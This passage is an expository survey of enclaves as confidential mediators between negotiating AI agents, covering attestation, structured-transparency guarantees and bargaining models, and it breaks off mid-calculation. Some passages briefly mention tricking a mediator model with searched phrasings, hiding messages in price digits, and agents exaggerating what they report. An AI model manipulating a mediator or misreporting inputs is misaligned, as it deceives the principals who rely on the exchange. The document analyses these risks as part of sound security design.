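# Trusted execution environments as confidential mediators between AI agents

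## How an enclave can stand between two agents

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a protected part of a computer where a program can work on data that the computer's operator is not supposed to be able to read or change. The large cloud companies rent enclaves to customers who want to keep their data from the cloud company itself. From 2025 on, several groups of researchers proposed putting an enclave between AI agents that act for different people or firms. The agents could work with each other's secrets inside the enclave, which would release only a result that both sides agree on.

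The underlying problem is older than AI. A seller has to show an invention to get paid for it, but a buyer who has seen it no longer needs to pay. *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) calls this a "fundamental paradox" in the demand for information. Suppose a laboratory has found a heat treatment that lets a cheap alloy survive inside a jet engine. An engine maker cannot tell what the recipe is worth before reading it, but after reading it could use it without paying. Economists call such unpaid use of a disclosed secret expropriation.

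Arrow expected buyers to base what they pay on something like the average value of such information in the past. *Conditional Recall* (2025), a game-theoretic treatment of forgetting, extends this reasoning to the collapse of the market. At an average price, sellers of unusually valuable information do badly and leave, which lowers the average and drives out more sellers, until only worthless information is for sale.

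The law helps only in part, because the injured party has to notice the misuse, prove it and sue to enforce a patent or non-disclosure agreement. *NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier study of 1,600 start-ups looking for funding, which found that many investments never happen because founders fear that the investor will copy them.

In the AI version of the story, the laboratory and the engine maker are principals, the people or organisations for whom agents act. Each sends an AI agent to negotiate. A program or party called a mediator may sit between them, taking private inputs from several sides and returning a result or recommendation to each. The goal is conditional disclosure, which means the engine maker receives the recipe only if a stated condition holds, such as both sides agreeing on a price.

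Agents make this easier because a program's memory can be erased, while a human engineer who has read the recipe can't choose to forget it. *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets* (2024) describes a simulated marketplace in which language-model agents inspect information for a buyer and forget it afterwards. But if the buyer's agent runs on the buyer's server, the seller has only the buyer's word that nobody kept a copy. If it runs on the seller's server, the seller can read the buyer's budget. An enclave is meant to avoid both problems by running the agent on a machine that neither of them can look into.

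### What the hardware does

*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) lists three properties of an enclave: isolation, protected memory and remote attestation. AMD's SEV-SNP, a widely available design, shows how they work on a real chip. This account follows *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), a primer from the company Confidential.ai.

An enclave must first be isolated from the machine it runs on. On an ordinary rented server, many customers' virtual machines (complete computers in software) share one physical machine, and the program that runs them, called the hypervisor, can read all of their memory. SEV-SNP was designed on the assumption that the host, meaning the machine's operator and all software outside the enclave, is hostile. The processor keeps a table of which virtual machine owns each page of memory, checks it on every relevant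 access, and raises a fault if the host has swapped, moved or replayed a page.

The second property is encrypted memory. A small security processor on the same chip generates a random key for each virtual machine and never releases it in readable form. Circuits in the memory controller encrypt data as it leaves the chip and decrypt it as it returns, so a host that dumps the memory gets ciphertext.

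Neither of these helps a remote laboratory unless it can find out what is running inside the virtual machine. So, as the virtual machine loads, the security processor computes a measurement, a cryptographic hash of the code and configuration. A hash is a short value that nobody can feasibly reproduce from different content. AMD's processor computes the measurement page by page, each time hashing together the running value and the page's contents, address, type and permissions. Changing one byte or loading the same pages in another order gives a different final value.

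Remote attestation turns the measurement into evidence for outsiders. In the notation of Duddu and He, slightly simplified, the hardware produces

σ = Sign(sk, Hash(code), nonce)

where sk is the attestation key, a secret signing key that the hardware protects, and the nonce is a random number that the verifier has just picked. The verifier checks the signature σ against the matching public key. If the signature is valid and the hash is the expected one, a genuine enclave started with that code. The nonce prevents anyone from replaying an old attestation, since nobody could have signed this particular number before the verifier chose it.

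The verifier also needs a reason to believe that the public key belongs to a real chip, which a chain of certificates provides. AMD's root key signs an intermediate key for each processor family, and the intermediate key signs a certificate for the individual chip. The chip's own key derives from secrets fused into the silicon at manufacture and from the firmware version. Intel's chain is similar. *SoK* (2025), a survey of confidential virtual machines in public clouds, describes a special Intel enclave that signs the report and whose certificates lead back to an Intel certificate authority. A careful verifier keeps its own copy of the manufacturer's root certificate, because an attacker on the network could otherwise supply a fake one.

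A valid attestation shows that a good enclave exists somewhere, but not that the verifier is connected to it. AMD's report therefore includes a 64-byte field that the enclave can fill with any data. The enclave generates a new key pair for an encrypted connection, hashes the public key together with the verifier's nonce, and puts the result in that field. The hardware then signs the whole report. If the verifier finds the right hash in the field, it knows that the encrypted channel ends inside the attested enclave and not at a program the host runs in between.

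### Who must still be trusted

Users of an enclave have fewer parties to trust, but they still have some. With SEV-SNP, they trust the standard cryptography, and they trust AMD to have built the chip without back doors, to guard its root keys and to write sound firmware. As Asad and colleagues point out, they also trust whoever physically holds the machine not to attack it with probes and soldering irons. In a cloud, this is normally the same company that runs the hypervisor, so users who don't have to trust the company's software still have to trust it with the hardware. The guarantee also excludes leakage through side channels, which are unintended signals, such as timing, from which an observer can infer a secret.

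Both sides also have to trust the code inside the enclave. A measurement identifies a program but does not show whether it behaves well. If the negotiating program has a bug that prints the recipe into the log, attestation will confirm that this program is running without revealing the bug. The measurement also describes only the state at launch. AMD's launch measurement does not cover files that the machine reads from disk after booting, which usually include a language model's weights. The measured code has to check those files itself against hashes that both sides know. Intel's newer design has four additional registers in which firmware can record what happens after launch.

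### Processes, virtual machines and graphics processors

Manufacturers draw the protected boundary in different places. Intel's older technology, SGX, protects a single process, or part of one. Little else needs to be trusted, but developers originally had to split their programs by hand into protected and unprotected parts. A thin layer such as Gramine, an open-source library that stands in for the operating system, now spares them most of that work, though unusual system calls can still be slow.

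Confidential virtual machines protect a whole virtual machine, including its operating system. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX are both of this type. According to *Intel TDX Demystified* (2023), TDX arrived with the fourth generation of Xeon server processors and still relies on SGX for attestation. Ordinary Linux software runs in confidential virtual machines more or less unchanged, but the whole operating system is inside the boundary, so a flaw in any of its components can expose the secret.

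Nvidia first offered a confidential mode for its graphics processors with the H100. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) and *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025) both describe the mode as an extension of a protected CPU, and the latter specifies that the host must have SEV-SNP or TDX. The graphics processor starts in a confidential state, encrypts its link to the virtual machine, and issues its own attestation report. A remote party checks both this report from Nvidia and the virtual machine's report from Intel or AMD, so it must trust two manufacturers.

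A small language model could do without all this and run in SGX. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) ran the Llama 2 models on Intel CPUs. On one processor socket, throughput was about 5 to 6% lower in SGX and 6 to 11% lower in TDX than on an unprotected machine. SGX was a little faster, but TDX was much easier to use. SGX's protected memory cache is also limited, and paging beyond it is slow. The largest model, with 70 billion parameters, did not fit into the memory of one socket, and under TDX it no longer met their target of 200 milliseconds per word, roughly human reading speed. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and for an agent as capable as a current frontier model the practical choice is a graphics processor, which in Nvidia's confidential mode requires a confidential virtual machine around it.

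Slower speed is no longer much of an objection. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same host with protection on and off. With protection on, a model of 229 billion parameters ran about 1.5% slower on four of Nvidia's B200 processors and about 3% slower on eight. Badly configured software ran 30 to 40% slower. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which benefits if the measured slowdown is small, and they tested only speed, assuming that the security guarantee holds.

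The guarantee is also weaker on graphics processors. Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, note that the H100 and H200, unlike CPUs, have no mechanism to keep data in their own memory confidential or to ensure that none of it remains there, so operators have to isolate the machines and cycle the power. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) reports that when a model spans several of Nvidia's newer B300 processors, a customer can verify each processor's mode but not yet the software and routing tables that govern the network between them.

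### One session from start to finish

A sale of the alloy recipe could use these parts as follows, with bargaining steps from Stephenson and colleagues and checks from Asad and colleagues.

1. The laboratory and the engine maker agree on a program. Both read its source, build it themselves and compute the measurement they expect to see. The build has to be reproducible to the byte, since even a timestamp in a file changes the hash.
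2. A cloud company starts the program in an enclave. Neither principal should own the machine, given that the design trusts its physical owner.
3. Each side sends a nonce and gets back an attestation. It checks the certificates, the signature, the measurement, the firmware version, whether debugging is off, and whether the hash of the channel's key is in its place. If anything is wrong, it sends nothing.
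4. Over the encrypted channel the laboratory sends the recipe, its test data and the lowest price it would take. The engine maker sends its technical requirements and a budget that its agent cannot exceed.
5. Inside the enclave the program examines the recipe against the requirements and looks for a price.
6. If both sides' agents indicate acceptance, the recipe goes to the engine maker and the money to the laboratory. If either indicates exit, or an agreed time runs out, the program deletes the session and stops.

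After a failed session, the engine maker should know only that there was no deal. The secret is fairly easy to delete if it has only ever been in encrypted memory, because the key to that memory never left the chip. Deletion is harder if the program has written anything to disk, so the program must not do that.

SEV-SNP does not guarantee that the enclave keeps running. The host can shut it down at any time, including between delivery and payment in the last step. Stephenson and colleagues therefore use a smart contract, a program on a blockchain, to release the invention and the payment together.

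### One mediator or two negotiators

What actually does the thinking in step 5? There are two answers in the literature.

Shumailov and colleagues propose that both sides send their inputs to a single model. The parties agree beforehand on the model, its prompt, the inputs it accepts and the outputs it may give. Their simplest example is the millionaires' problem, in which two people want to learn who is richer without revealing their wealth. The inputs are two whole numbers, and the only permitted outputs are "first" and "second". In the alloy case, the permitted outputs might be a price or the words "no deal". The model must also be stateless, meaning that it keeps nothing between sessions. Both sides know exactly what the mediator has been told to do, and the short list of outputs limits how much the model can leak. But both have to trust that one model is competent and fair to each of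 them. They also have to be able to check which model it is, which in practice favours models with public weights. Duddu and He have built a system of this kind.

Stephenson and colleagues put two agents, each with private instructions from its principal, into one enclave. The laboratory's agent shows the engine maker's agent the whole recipe, and the two bargain. Because the buyer's agent can see everything, it knows which questions to ask and can follow up on whatever looks odd. Cryptographic proofs cover only selected properties, so a buyer who relies on them has to know in advance what to ask for. The paper illustrates this with a joke about a buyer who wants a forklift, pays after receiving proof that the item lifts 10,000 pounds and burns little gasoline, and is sent an elephant.

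In this layout, an agent loyal to the buyer holds the seller's secret. Keeping that secret from the buyer depends on the common program around the two agents, which must let nothing out before a deal except acceptance, exit and a price. It may also need to round the price so that nobody can hide a message in the last digits. The common program's measurement is the one both principals have to check.

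*When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of confidential computing for AI agents, describes a third arrangement, in which each agent runs in its own enclave. This suits firms that do not want to put their agent on a shared machine. But the laboratory then has to send its recipe from its own enclave to the engine maker's, so it must verify the code that will hold the recipe there, and verify it again whenever the engine maker updates its agent.

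## Five guarantees a confidential mediator would have to give

In a merger, both sides have more to hide than a price. Suppose a large maker of hospital scanners is considering buying a smaller rival, and each company sends an agent into an enclave to find out whether a deal makes sense. The seller would have to show its customer contracts and margins, and the buyer its plans for the combined business. If the talks fail, the two companies go back to competing, and each still knows what it learned about the other.

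Structured transparency is a framework for working out what can go wrong in such an exchange and how to prevent it. Trask and colleagues proposed it in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020, revised 2024). They start from the copy problem: once the buyer has a copy of the contracts, the seller can no longer control what happens to them. They consider this unsolvable, but they think technology can help with three other problems that make it worse.

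One problem is bundling, which means that proving one fact can require revealing others. A barman checking a customer's age has to look at the whole driver's licence, because a date of birth cut out of the card would prove nothing. Likewise, the seller may want to show only that no single customer brings in more than a tenth of its revenue, but the proof is a ledger full of customers' names. Another problem, the edit problem, is that whoever stores the ledger can change it before sending it, and the recipient can't tell.

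The two companies could hire an accounting firm to hold both sets of books and report only what matters. The accounting firm would then know more than either company, and somebody would have to watch it. Trask and colleagues call this the recursive enforcement problem. Bluemke, Collins and colleagues (2023) apply their framework to the oversight of AI in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* and call the problem recursive oversight.

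An enclave is supposed to process confidential data without letting its operator read it. The framework requires five guarantees, and isolation, protected memory and attestation provide only some of them.

### Input privacy

Input privacy is the ability to process information without gaining readable access to it. In the merger, the cloud company's machine processes both companies' books, but the cloud company sees only ciphertext. Enclaves are built to provide input privacy, and they do so on their own if the hardware works as designed.

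Cryptography can do the same without special hardware, but Bluemke and colleagues note that homomorphic encryption, which computes directly on encrypted data, needs heavy computation even for simple tasks. Secure multi-party computation, in which the parties run a joint calculation by exchanging protected messages, needs less computation but far more network traffic.

Shumailov and colleagues give an example where cryptography is good enough. Two companies want to know how many age groups they both sell to. Each describes its customers as a row of ones and zeros, such as 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 for a firm that sells to the two youngest of five groups. A circuit with one AND gate per group and an adder gives the answer. One company encrypts the circuit, and the other evaluates it without seeing the values inside. For a circuit this small, that probably takes less computation than running a language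 model. But the computation grows with the circuit, and nobody knows how to write "do these two businesses fit together?" as a circuit. An enclave, by contrast, runs ordinary software, including a model that reads contracts.

### Output privacy

Output privacy means that whoever receives a result cannot infer the inputs from it. The enclave alone does not provide this, because it delivers whatever the program outputs.

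Take the simplest possible program, which compares two prices. As far as the buyer knows, the lowest price the seller would take (its ask) is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 million dollars. The buyer's agent stops at 60. The program announces "no deal" and deletes everything else. The buyer now knows that the ask lies between 60 and 100. For any ask *a* in that range, the probability density has risen from 1/100 to

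f(a | no deal) = (1/100) / P(a > 60) = (1/100) / (40/100) = 1/40

and below 60 it has fallen to zero. The buyer's average estimate has moved from 50 to 80. The seller learns something too: if its ask was 75, it now knows that the buyer's limit is below 75.

A successful session can reveal even more. If the program sets the price halfway between the seller's ask and the buyer's limit of 60, and announces 51, the buyer can calculate that the ask was 2 × 51 − 60 = 42. A buyer who can still back out then has a reason to do so, because the seller asked for only 42.

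Neither perfect hardware nor multi-party computation would prevent this, because the answer itself reveals the information. The program could make the answer less revealing by calling off a quarter of all sessions at random. After "no deal", the probability that the ask is above 60 would then be 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.25), or about 73%, instead of 100%. But a quarter of the mergers that both sides wanted would fail. Real negotiations already have some of this uncertainty, since the buyer's agent might reject a deal for another reason, such as a lawsuit it found in the seller's files.

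The usual tool for output privacy is differential privacy, which adds random noise to results to strictly limit what anyone can infer about a single input. Trask and colleagues see its main use in statistics over many people, such as a census. It suits a merger badly because, in its strict form, any result that is possible for one ask must be possible for every other ask, so the program would sometimes have to announce a deal that the seller had refused.

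The companies can restrict how much the answer reveals by keeping it short. A yes or no carries at most one bit of information on average, and a whole-number price from 0 to 100 carries less than seven bits. A paragraph explaining why the merger makes no sense could contain almost anything from the books. Even short answers add up if the buyer can ask again with a new limit each time.

### Input verification

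Input verification means being able to check that information comes from a trusted source or has some stated attribute. Attestation does not provide this. If the seller supplies a ledger of invented customers, a genuine enclave running exactly the agreed program will still calculate margins from it.

An exchange needs this guarantee when a participant has a reason to falsify its data, as a company up for sale obviously does. The households that Trask and colleagues describe don't need it, because they share smart-meter readings to save energy and have no reason to falsify them.

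Digital signatures work well with an enclave. If the seller's auditor signs the ledger, the program can check the signature inside the enclave and tell the buyer only that no customer accounts for more than a tenth of revenue. This addresses both the bundling problem and the edit problem. Trask and colleagues call input verification perhaps the most promising and least used part of their toolkit, and attribute the low use to a lack of awareness and of usable software. Researchers have built prototypes that authenticate private inputs to an enclave.

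A signature shows who signed the ledger and that nobody has changed it since, but the auditor may have signed a false ledger. No outsider can vouch for some inputs, such as the lowest price the seller's directors would accept. For these, the program has to rely on what the agent reports, and the agent may exaggerate.

### Output verification

Output verification lets a party check how a result came about. The enclave provides part of this guarantee. If the measured program compares the mediating model's weights with an agreed hash before loading them, both companies know that the agreed model is in use. But they cannot learn from the hash whether the model can interpret a balance sheet correctly or tends to favor larger companies. The hash also does not link a particular answer to the model and the input documents.

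Property attestation is meant to close some of this gap. A property here is a relation between an operation, its inputs and its outputs, for example "this score is the result of running this model on this test". In *PAL*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) built a system for large language models on an Intel TDX machine with an Nvidia H100. A measured program inside the enclave loads the inputs, runs the operation, and hashes the inputs and outputs. It puts these hashes into the attestation report together with a challenge from outside, and the hardware signs the report. The record also includes the graphics processor's attestation.

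For a test of the model's ability, the signed record contains

h(model), h(tokenizer), h(test set), h(score)

where h is a hash function and the tokenizer is the component that turns text into numbers for the model. For a single answer it contains

h(question), h(model), h(tokenizer), h(answer)

and for a conversation it also contains a hash of everything exchanged so far.

Both records include h(model), so the companies can use it to link them. They might agree beforehand on a test made of past mergers whose outcomes they know. One record then shows how the model scored on that test, and the other shows that the same model produced today's answer. Neither company has to see the weights, so the mediator could be a model whose developer keeps them secret. The companies still have to agree on a meaningful test, and a good score on past mergers may not predict how well the model assesses this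 one.

Hashing alone may also fail to hide a short input. Nobody can guess a whole ledger from its hash, but if a price is a whole number from 0 to 100, anyone can hash all 101 possibilities and see which one matches. A mediator that publishes hashes of prices would have to combine each price with a secret random value before hashing it.

Large collections of documents raise another difficulty, because they may have to stay on a disk that the host controls. The host could then swap a record between the moment the program hashes it and the moment the program uses it. Chantasantitam and colleagues therefore hash each record as it enters the enclave, together with its position, and multiply the results modulo a large prime *q*:

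H = h(d₁, 1) × h(d₂, 2) × … × h(dₙ, n) mod q

The product is the same whatever order the records are read in, so the program can read them in random order, as training software usually does. If the host replaces a record or moves it to another position, the product changes. The method works only if the program reads every record exactly once.

With the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, proving a single answer lengthened the run from 14.5 to 43.3 seconds. Nearly all of the extra time went to hashing, which took longer for larger models. A session of fifty questions needed about the same total amount of hashing, so proofs lengthened it by only 13%, from 227 to 256 seconds, a delay that hardly matters in a merger negotiation.

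A valid proof can still mislead, because language models often answer differently between runs. Whoever controls the machine could run the mediator ten times and pass on only the answer that suits one side. Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest that the verifier issue challenges that expire, or accept only proofs that cover a whole session. They also used Tamarin, a tool that searches formal models of protocols for attacks, to check their protocol, and found that its guarantees held. Their model assumes the hardware's protection works and leaves out side channels and physical attacks.

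### Flow governance

Flow governance concerns who may change the arrangement. Bluemke and colleagues compare it to a safe-deposit box with several keys. An enclave does not determine who has this power. *Dstack* (2025), a framework for running packaged programs in enclaves, states that the hardware cannot by itself stop administrators from deploying malicious code. Attestation lets anyone who checks again detect a changed program, but someone has to do the check and be able to reject the change.

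A data owner can use encryption keys to refuse access to unapproved programs. Suppose the seller encrypts its ledger, and its key server releases the key only to an enclave with an approved measurement. If the cloud company changes the program, the new version can't get the key to decrypt the ledger. Whoever controls the list of approved measurements therefore decides which programs can act as the mediator.

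Dstack keeps this list in a smart contract, which adds a new version's hash only after receiving a set number of signatures. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) suggests, for future work, that two parties separately approve each new version and release the key only after the new instance passes attestation. They would also have to retire the old instance without disrupting running requests.

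With two companies, this gives each a veto, which protects both until they disagree. They are likely to disagree about security updates. *SRAS* (2024), a scheme for attestation among several parties, notes that some users reject the manufacturer's security updates because restarting takes too long or because they consider the risk acceptable. The scheme lets participants run different platform versions as long as the others accept this. In a merger, the company with the more valuable secrets may well not accept it.

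A third key holder could break the deadlock. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of hardware rules that several parties can update, describes approval by *k* of *n* parties. If the companies add their auditor and require two of three signatures, neither company can block a repair alone. But the auditor and the buyer can then approve code that handles the seller's secrets even if the seller objects. The study also notes that an update can change the rules for accepting later updates, so the key holders could vote to lower the threshold. The seller is fully protected only if it keeps sole control of the key to its own ledger and accepts the deadlocks.

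All of this assumes that the people who sign have read the code. *Defining DLT Immutability* (2025), a survey of people who run blockchain nodes, gives some reason to doubt that. One operator reported reviewing the code about 90% of the time, but another said they did not understand it well enough to verify it. A third complained that developers sometimes publish the source only hours before an upgrade. Companies with billions at stake would presumably look harder. For a single merger, they can also avoid last-minute upgrades by freezing the code until the session ends, but a mediation service that runs for years cannot do that.

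### A language model as the third party

The five guarantees don't specify what kind of program the mediator is. Shumailov and colleagues use a shared model as the mediator and call their version a trusted capable model environment. As in multi-party computation, parties with private data x₁, …, xₙ want to learn y = F(x₁, …, xₙ) and nothing else about each other's data. The model computes F as accurately as the parties require.

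These conditions overlap with the five guarantees but don't match them one to one. Statelessness supports input privacy and keeps one session's secrets out of the next session's answers. Control of the information flow supports output privacy by limiting what the model may output, and output verification by including a way to check that the agreed model, prompt and limits are in force. The flow must also be frozen and agreed by everyone, which is a simple form of flow governance with no procedure for updates.

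Input verification has no counterpart in the proposal. An input constraint can require a price to be a 32-bit integer, but it can't ensure that the price is reported truthfully. Shumailov and colleagues do add a condition that the five guarantees lack, which is that the model must be trustworthy and capable. Output verification can establish that the agreed calculation took place, but when that calculation uses a language model, the answer can still be wrong.

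Most of the proposed applications have not been built. In the one most like a merger, research groups submit lists of their current projects and learn only whether they are competing. In another, a regulator and a business agree on a model that inspects the business's systems and answers "yes" or "no" to whether the business stores private data dangerously. In a third, a company refuses to show the other side its agent's source code, so a public model reads the code during attestation and checks it against the other side's concerns. This provides only a "soft guarantee", since the model may miss something.

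The guarantees here rest on judgements about a model's behaviour, whereas cryptographic protocols come with proofs. This is partly unavoidable, because a request in ordinary language may not correspond to any exact function F. The choice of model also involves a trade-off, because full attestation favours models with public weights, but public weights let either company search for wording that tricks the mediator. The buyer could try thousands of phrasings of its merger plan on its own copy and submit the one that gets the lowest price.

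Their only experiment tested competence. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small model from 2024, a thousand random graphs of 5 to 25 nodes with proposed colourings in three colours, and asked whether any two connected nodes had the same colour. It was right 35% of the time. When it approved a colouring, it was correct 83% of the time, but it recognised only 14% of the valid ones. These figures imply that roughly three quarters of the colourings were valid, so approving every colouring would have scored about twice as well.

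The result is weak evidence about current models. A few lines of code also solve the task exactly. Shumailov and colleagues noticed that the model was better at writing such code than at checking the colouring directly, and they suggest combining models with conventional programs. In the merger, the model would read the contracts and ordinary code would compare the two prices.

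## Formal models in which secrecy makes disclosure worthwhile

A mediator that gave all five guarantees would still be useless if the laboratory with the alloy recipe preferred not to share it. That choice depends on the price the laboratory can expect and on what happens to the recipe if the talks fail. Economists and game theorists have modelled this choice for a single sale, and have also studied more generally what players gain when they can commit to forgetting something.

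### A sale without protection

In the model of Stephenson and colleagues, the recipe is worth ω to the engine maker. The value ω is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and only the laboratory knows it. If the laboratory exploits the recipe alone, it earns α₀ω, where α₀ is at most 1. It can also disclose a part of the recipe worth *d* and withhold the rest. The engine maker won't invest in anything it hasn't seen.

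Once it has seen the part worth *d*, the engine maker can pay a price *P* or simply use what it has learned:

- If it pays, the laboratory gets P + α₀(ω − d) and the engine maker gets d − P.
- If it doesn't pay, the laboratory gets α₀(ω − d) and the engine maker gets d.

At any price *P*, the engine maker is better off by exactly *P* if it doesn't pay. The laboratory foresees this and discloses nothing. With α₀ = 0.4 and a recipe worth 0.8, the laboratory earns 0.32 on its own and the engine maker earns nothing, so together they forgo 0.48 of the recipe's value.

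The model's baseline is harsh because it assumes that patents and non-disclosure agreements give the laboratory no protection. Where the law gives some protection, an enclave adds less than the model suggests. Stephenson and colleagues open their paper with the clockmaker John Harrison, who showed officials his marine chronometer and then struggled for decades to get his reward, but he did eventually get it with a king's help.

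### Bargaining inside the enclave

Now suppose the two sides can send agents into an enclave for a session like the one described earlier. If either side refuses, they are back in the situation above.

Stephenson and colleagues use the Nash bargaining solution to find the price. This standard formula maximises the product of what the two sides gain compared with having no agreement. For a fully disclosed recipe, the product is

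(P − α₀ω) × (ω − P)

It is largest when both gains are equal, which gives

P = θω, with θ = (1 + α₀)/2

For α₀ = 0.4, the laboratory's share θ is 0.7. The recipe worth 0.8 therefore sells for 0.56, and the engine maker keeps 0.24. The laboratory also gains 0.24, since it would have had 0.32 without the enclave.

The paper's main theorem covers agents that pursue their principals' interests without error, in hardware that can protect a secret of this value. The only equilibrium is then full disclosure at the price θω, and both sides do strictly better than without the enclave. The engine maker can no longer take the recipe for free, so the laboratory earns θ instead of α₀ on every part it shows. (If α₀ were exactly 1, the laboratory would do equally well alone and neither side would gain.)

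The hardware may be able to secure only part of the secret, say a part worth 0.5. The laboratory then shows that part, receives 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 for it, and exploits the remaining 0.3 alone for 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. In total, the laboratory gets 0.47 and the engine maker gets 0.15. Both still do better than without an enclave, but 0.18 of the possible 0.8 is lost.

This only works if the secret can be divided. A set of customer contracts can be divided, but half the instructions for a heat treatment might be worthless, or might let a good metallurgist guess the rest.

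Whether the recipe can be divided also matters for the engine maker's budget. In the main text, Stephenson and colleagues set the budget equal to ω, which the engine maker doesn't know. In the appendix, they set it to θ, the price of the most valuable recipe possible. They also concede that a buyer might choose a low budget as a bargaining tactic. If the engine maker gives its agent only 0.4, the laboratory still prefers that to the 0.32 it could earn alone, and the engine maker keeps 0.4 instead of 0.24. They answer that the seller can withhold part of the good. Here the laboratory would show only a part worth 0.57, for which 0.4 is the normal price, and exploit the rest itself. The laboratory would end up with 0.49 and the engine maker with 0.17, less than the 0.24 it would have kept without the tactic. The laboratory can't respond this way if the recipe is all or nothing.

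### Agents that pay the wrong price

Real agents make mistakes, so Stephenson and colleagues let the buyer's agent pay θω + *e*, where the error *e* is equally likely to take any value between −E and E. The seller's agent rejects any payment below θω, and the budget limits overpayment. The seller's agent can also err, but only by showing too little. That error shrinks the deal but still leaves the laboratory better off than if it had stayed out.

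At θ = 0.6, an engine maker without a budget cap breaks even on average when E reaches 0.4, and the cap raises this to 0.6. The cap helps much less when the laboratory has a better alternative. At θ = 0.7, as in the alloy example, the break-even value of E is 0.30 without the cap and about 0.36 with it. Because the cap has to be high enough for the best recipe, the agent can still pay 0.5 for a recipe worth 0.3.

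The appendix also describes a case in which the buyer can tolerate errors larger than the invention's entire value. This requires θ to be below 6/11, and therefore α₀ to be below 1/11, which means the laboratory would be almost unable to exploit its recipe alone.

Stephenson and colleagues conclude that the cap and the acceptance threshold preserve most of the efficiency gains, but their own calculation doesn't support this. Half of all errors are underpayments, and the seller's agent rejects every one, so half of the deals fail however small the errors are. The price only moves money between the two sides, so losing half of the deals means losing half of the total gain.

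The engine maker can easily offset small errors by telling its agent to offer slightly more than the target price. If errors are at most 0.05 and θ is 0.7, adding 0.05 keeps every offer from falling below the threshold and raises the engine maker's average profit from about 0.06 to 0.10. Stephenson and colleagues consider such a supplement only for very large errors, where it raises profit only if θ is below one half, and their bargaining formula never gives a θ that low. The laboratory could also lower its threshold, since it makes little sense to refuse 0.55 for a recipe that would otherwise earn 0.32.

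### Whether inspection reveals the value

The laboratory could avoid full disclosure by using cryptography to prove selected facts about its recipe. Stephenson and colleagues object that every proof requires a lot of computation and that the buyer has to know what to ask. Sellers whose goods have a hidden flaw benefit most when buyers don't know what to ask, which is the problem of adverse selection. The proofs can also reveal too much. Stephenson and colleagues note that announcing a controlled nuclear chain reaction during the Manhattan Project would have steered rival programmes away from dead ends. Likewise, if the laboratory proved that some cheap alloy survives in a jet engine, every competitor would know that the search is worth paying for.

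Inside an enclave the buyer's agent can read everything the seller supplies, but the seller still chooses what to supply. Suppose the engine maker sees a 10% chance that the alloy will last long enough. The laboratory has a successful furnace test that would raise this to 40%, but it also has a disappointing test in salty air, and the two results together justify only 20%. The probabilities come from an abstract example in *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026). If the seller is paid according to how valuable the information looks on inspection, it earns more by leaving out the salty-air test. This can't happen in the bargaining model, because showing less always makes the recipe look less valuable.

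A sceptical agent could treat a missing test as a bad result. *Conditional Recall* cites classic economic models in which such scepticism can force even sellers of poor goods to disclose. But the agent has to know which tests to expect, so scepticism reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose that the buyer's agent consult the market again before it decides. It might buy advice from another laboratory that has tested similar alloys, after inspecting that advice in the same way. It must keep whatever it buys until the final decision. In their example, an agent learns that raw legumes are toxic and that rice is unhealthy, then learns from a further note that boiling removes the toxins. If the agent uses this note only to decide which information to buy and then loses the note, it will choose rice, although boiled legumes would be better.

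They prove that no other purchasing protocol gives an ideally rational buyer a better expected result before it knows what sellers will offer, as long as each decision uses only information the buyer has paid for. Buying information this way helps only if someone else knows something relevant. Nobody may know anything relevant about a new recipe, and asking an outside expert can itself reveal what the recipe is about.

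Some evidence suggests that language models benefit from inspection. In the simulated marketplace of *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets*, GPT-4 and Llama 2 bought only the best passage 17 to 18% more often when they could read the text instead of just the titles. Their choices also depended on where passages appeared in the list. Both models date from 2023, and newer ones presumably read better. But the goods were passages from research papers that answered a given question, so the models could judge them by reading them, whereas an agent that reads a recipe for a metal still doesn't know whether the metal will crack.

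### Committing to forget

In the bargaining model, the enclave's ability to forget protects the seller. In *Conditional Recall*, Christoph Schlegel and Xinyuan Sun study this ability in other games. They imagine a pill called X that makes people forget chosen things, and treat an enclave that deletes its data as the equivalent for software.

Game theorists draw a game as a tree and group the points that a player can't tell apart into information sets. Suppose player 1 chooses A or B, and player 2 sees the choice before replying. Player 2 has two information sets, {A} and {B}, and can plan a different reply for each. If player 2 takes X, it forgets the choice. The two sets merge into one, {A then X, B then X}, and the reply can no longer depend on what player 1 did. Taking X can merge information sets but never split them. A player can take X once, remembers having taken it, and can't recover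 what it has forgotten.

The other players also see the player take X. Without this condition, forgetting wouldn't change what anyone expects, and so wouldn't change how anyone behaves. Remote attestation would meet this condition for an enclave.

To sell a secret using X, the seller first takes a deposit from the buyer and then lets the buyer inspect the secret. A buyer who doesn't want it takes X and gets the deposit back. Schlegel and Sun add that, after a successful sale, the buyer may require the seller to take X too, so that the seller can't sell the secret again. The engine maker would surely want this, but it would require the laboratory's staff to forget the recipe.

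Forgetting can also replace a promise about future prices. Suppose a pharmacist serves the same customer on two days. The customer values the medicine equally on both days, at some amount between 0 and 1. A pharmacist with a memory charges 0.3 on the first day. A customer who buys has revealed a high valuation and pays 0.6 on the second day, while one who doesn't buy gets the price of 0.3 again. Customers foresee this, so only those with a valuation of at least 0.6 buy on the first day. The pharmacist's average revenue is

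0.4 × (0.3 + 0.6) + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.45

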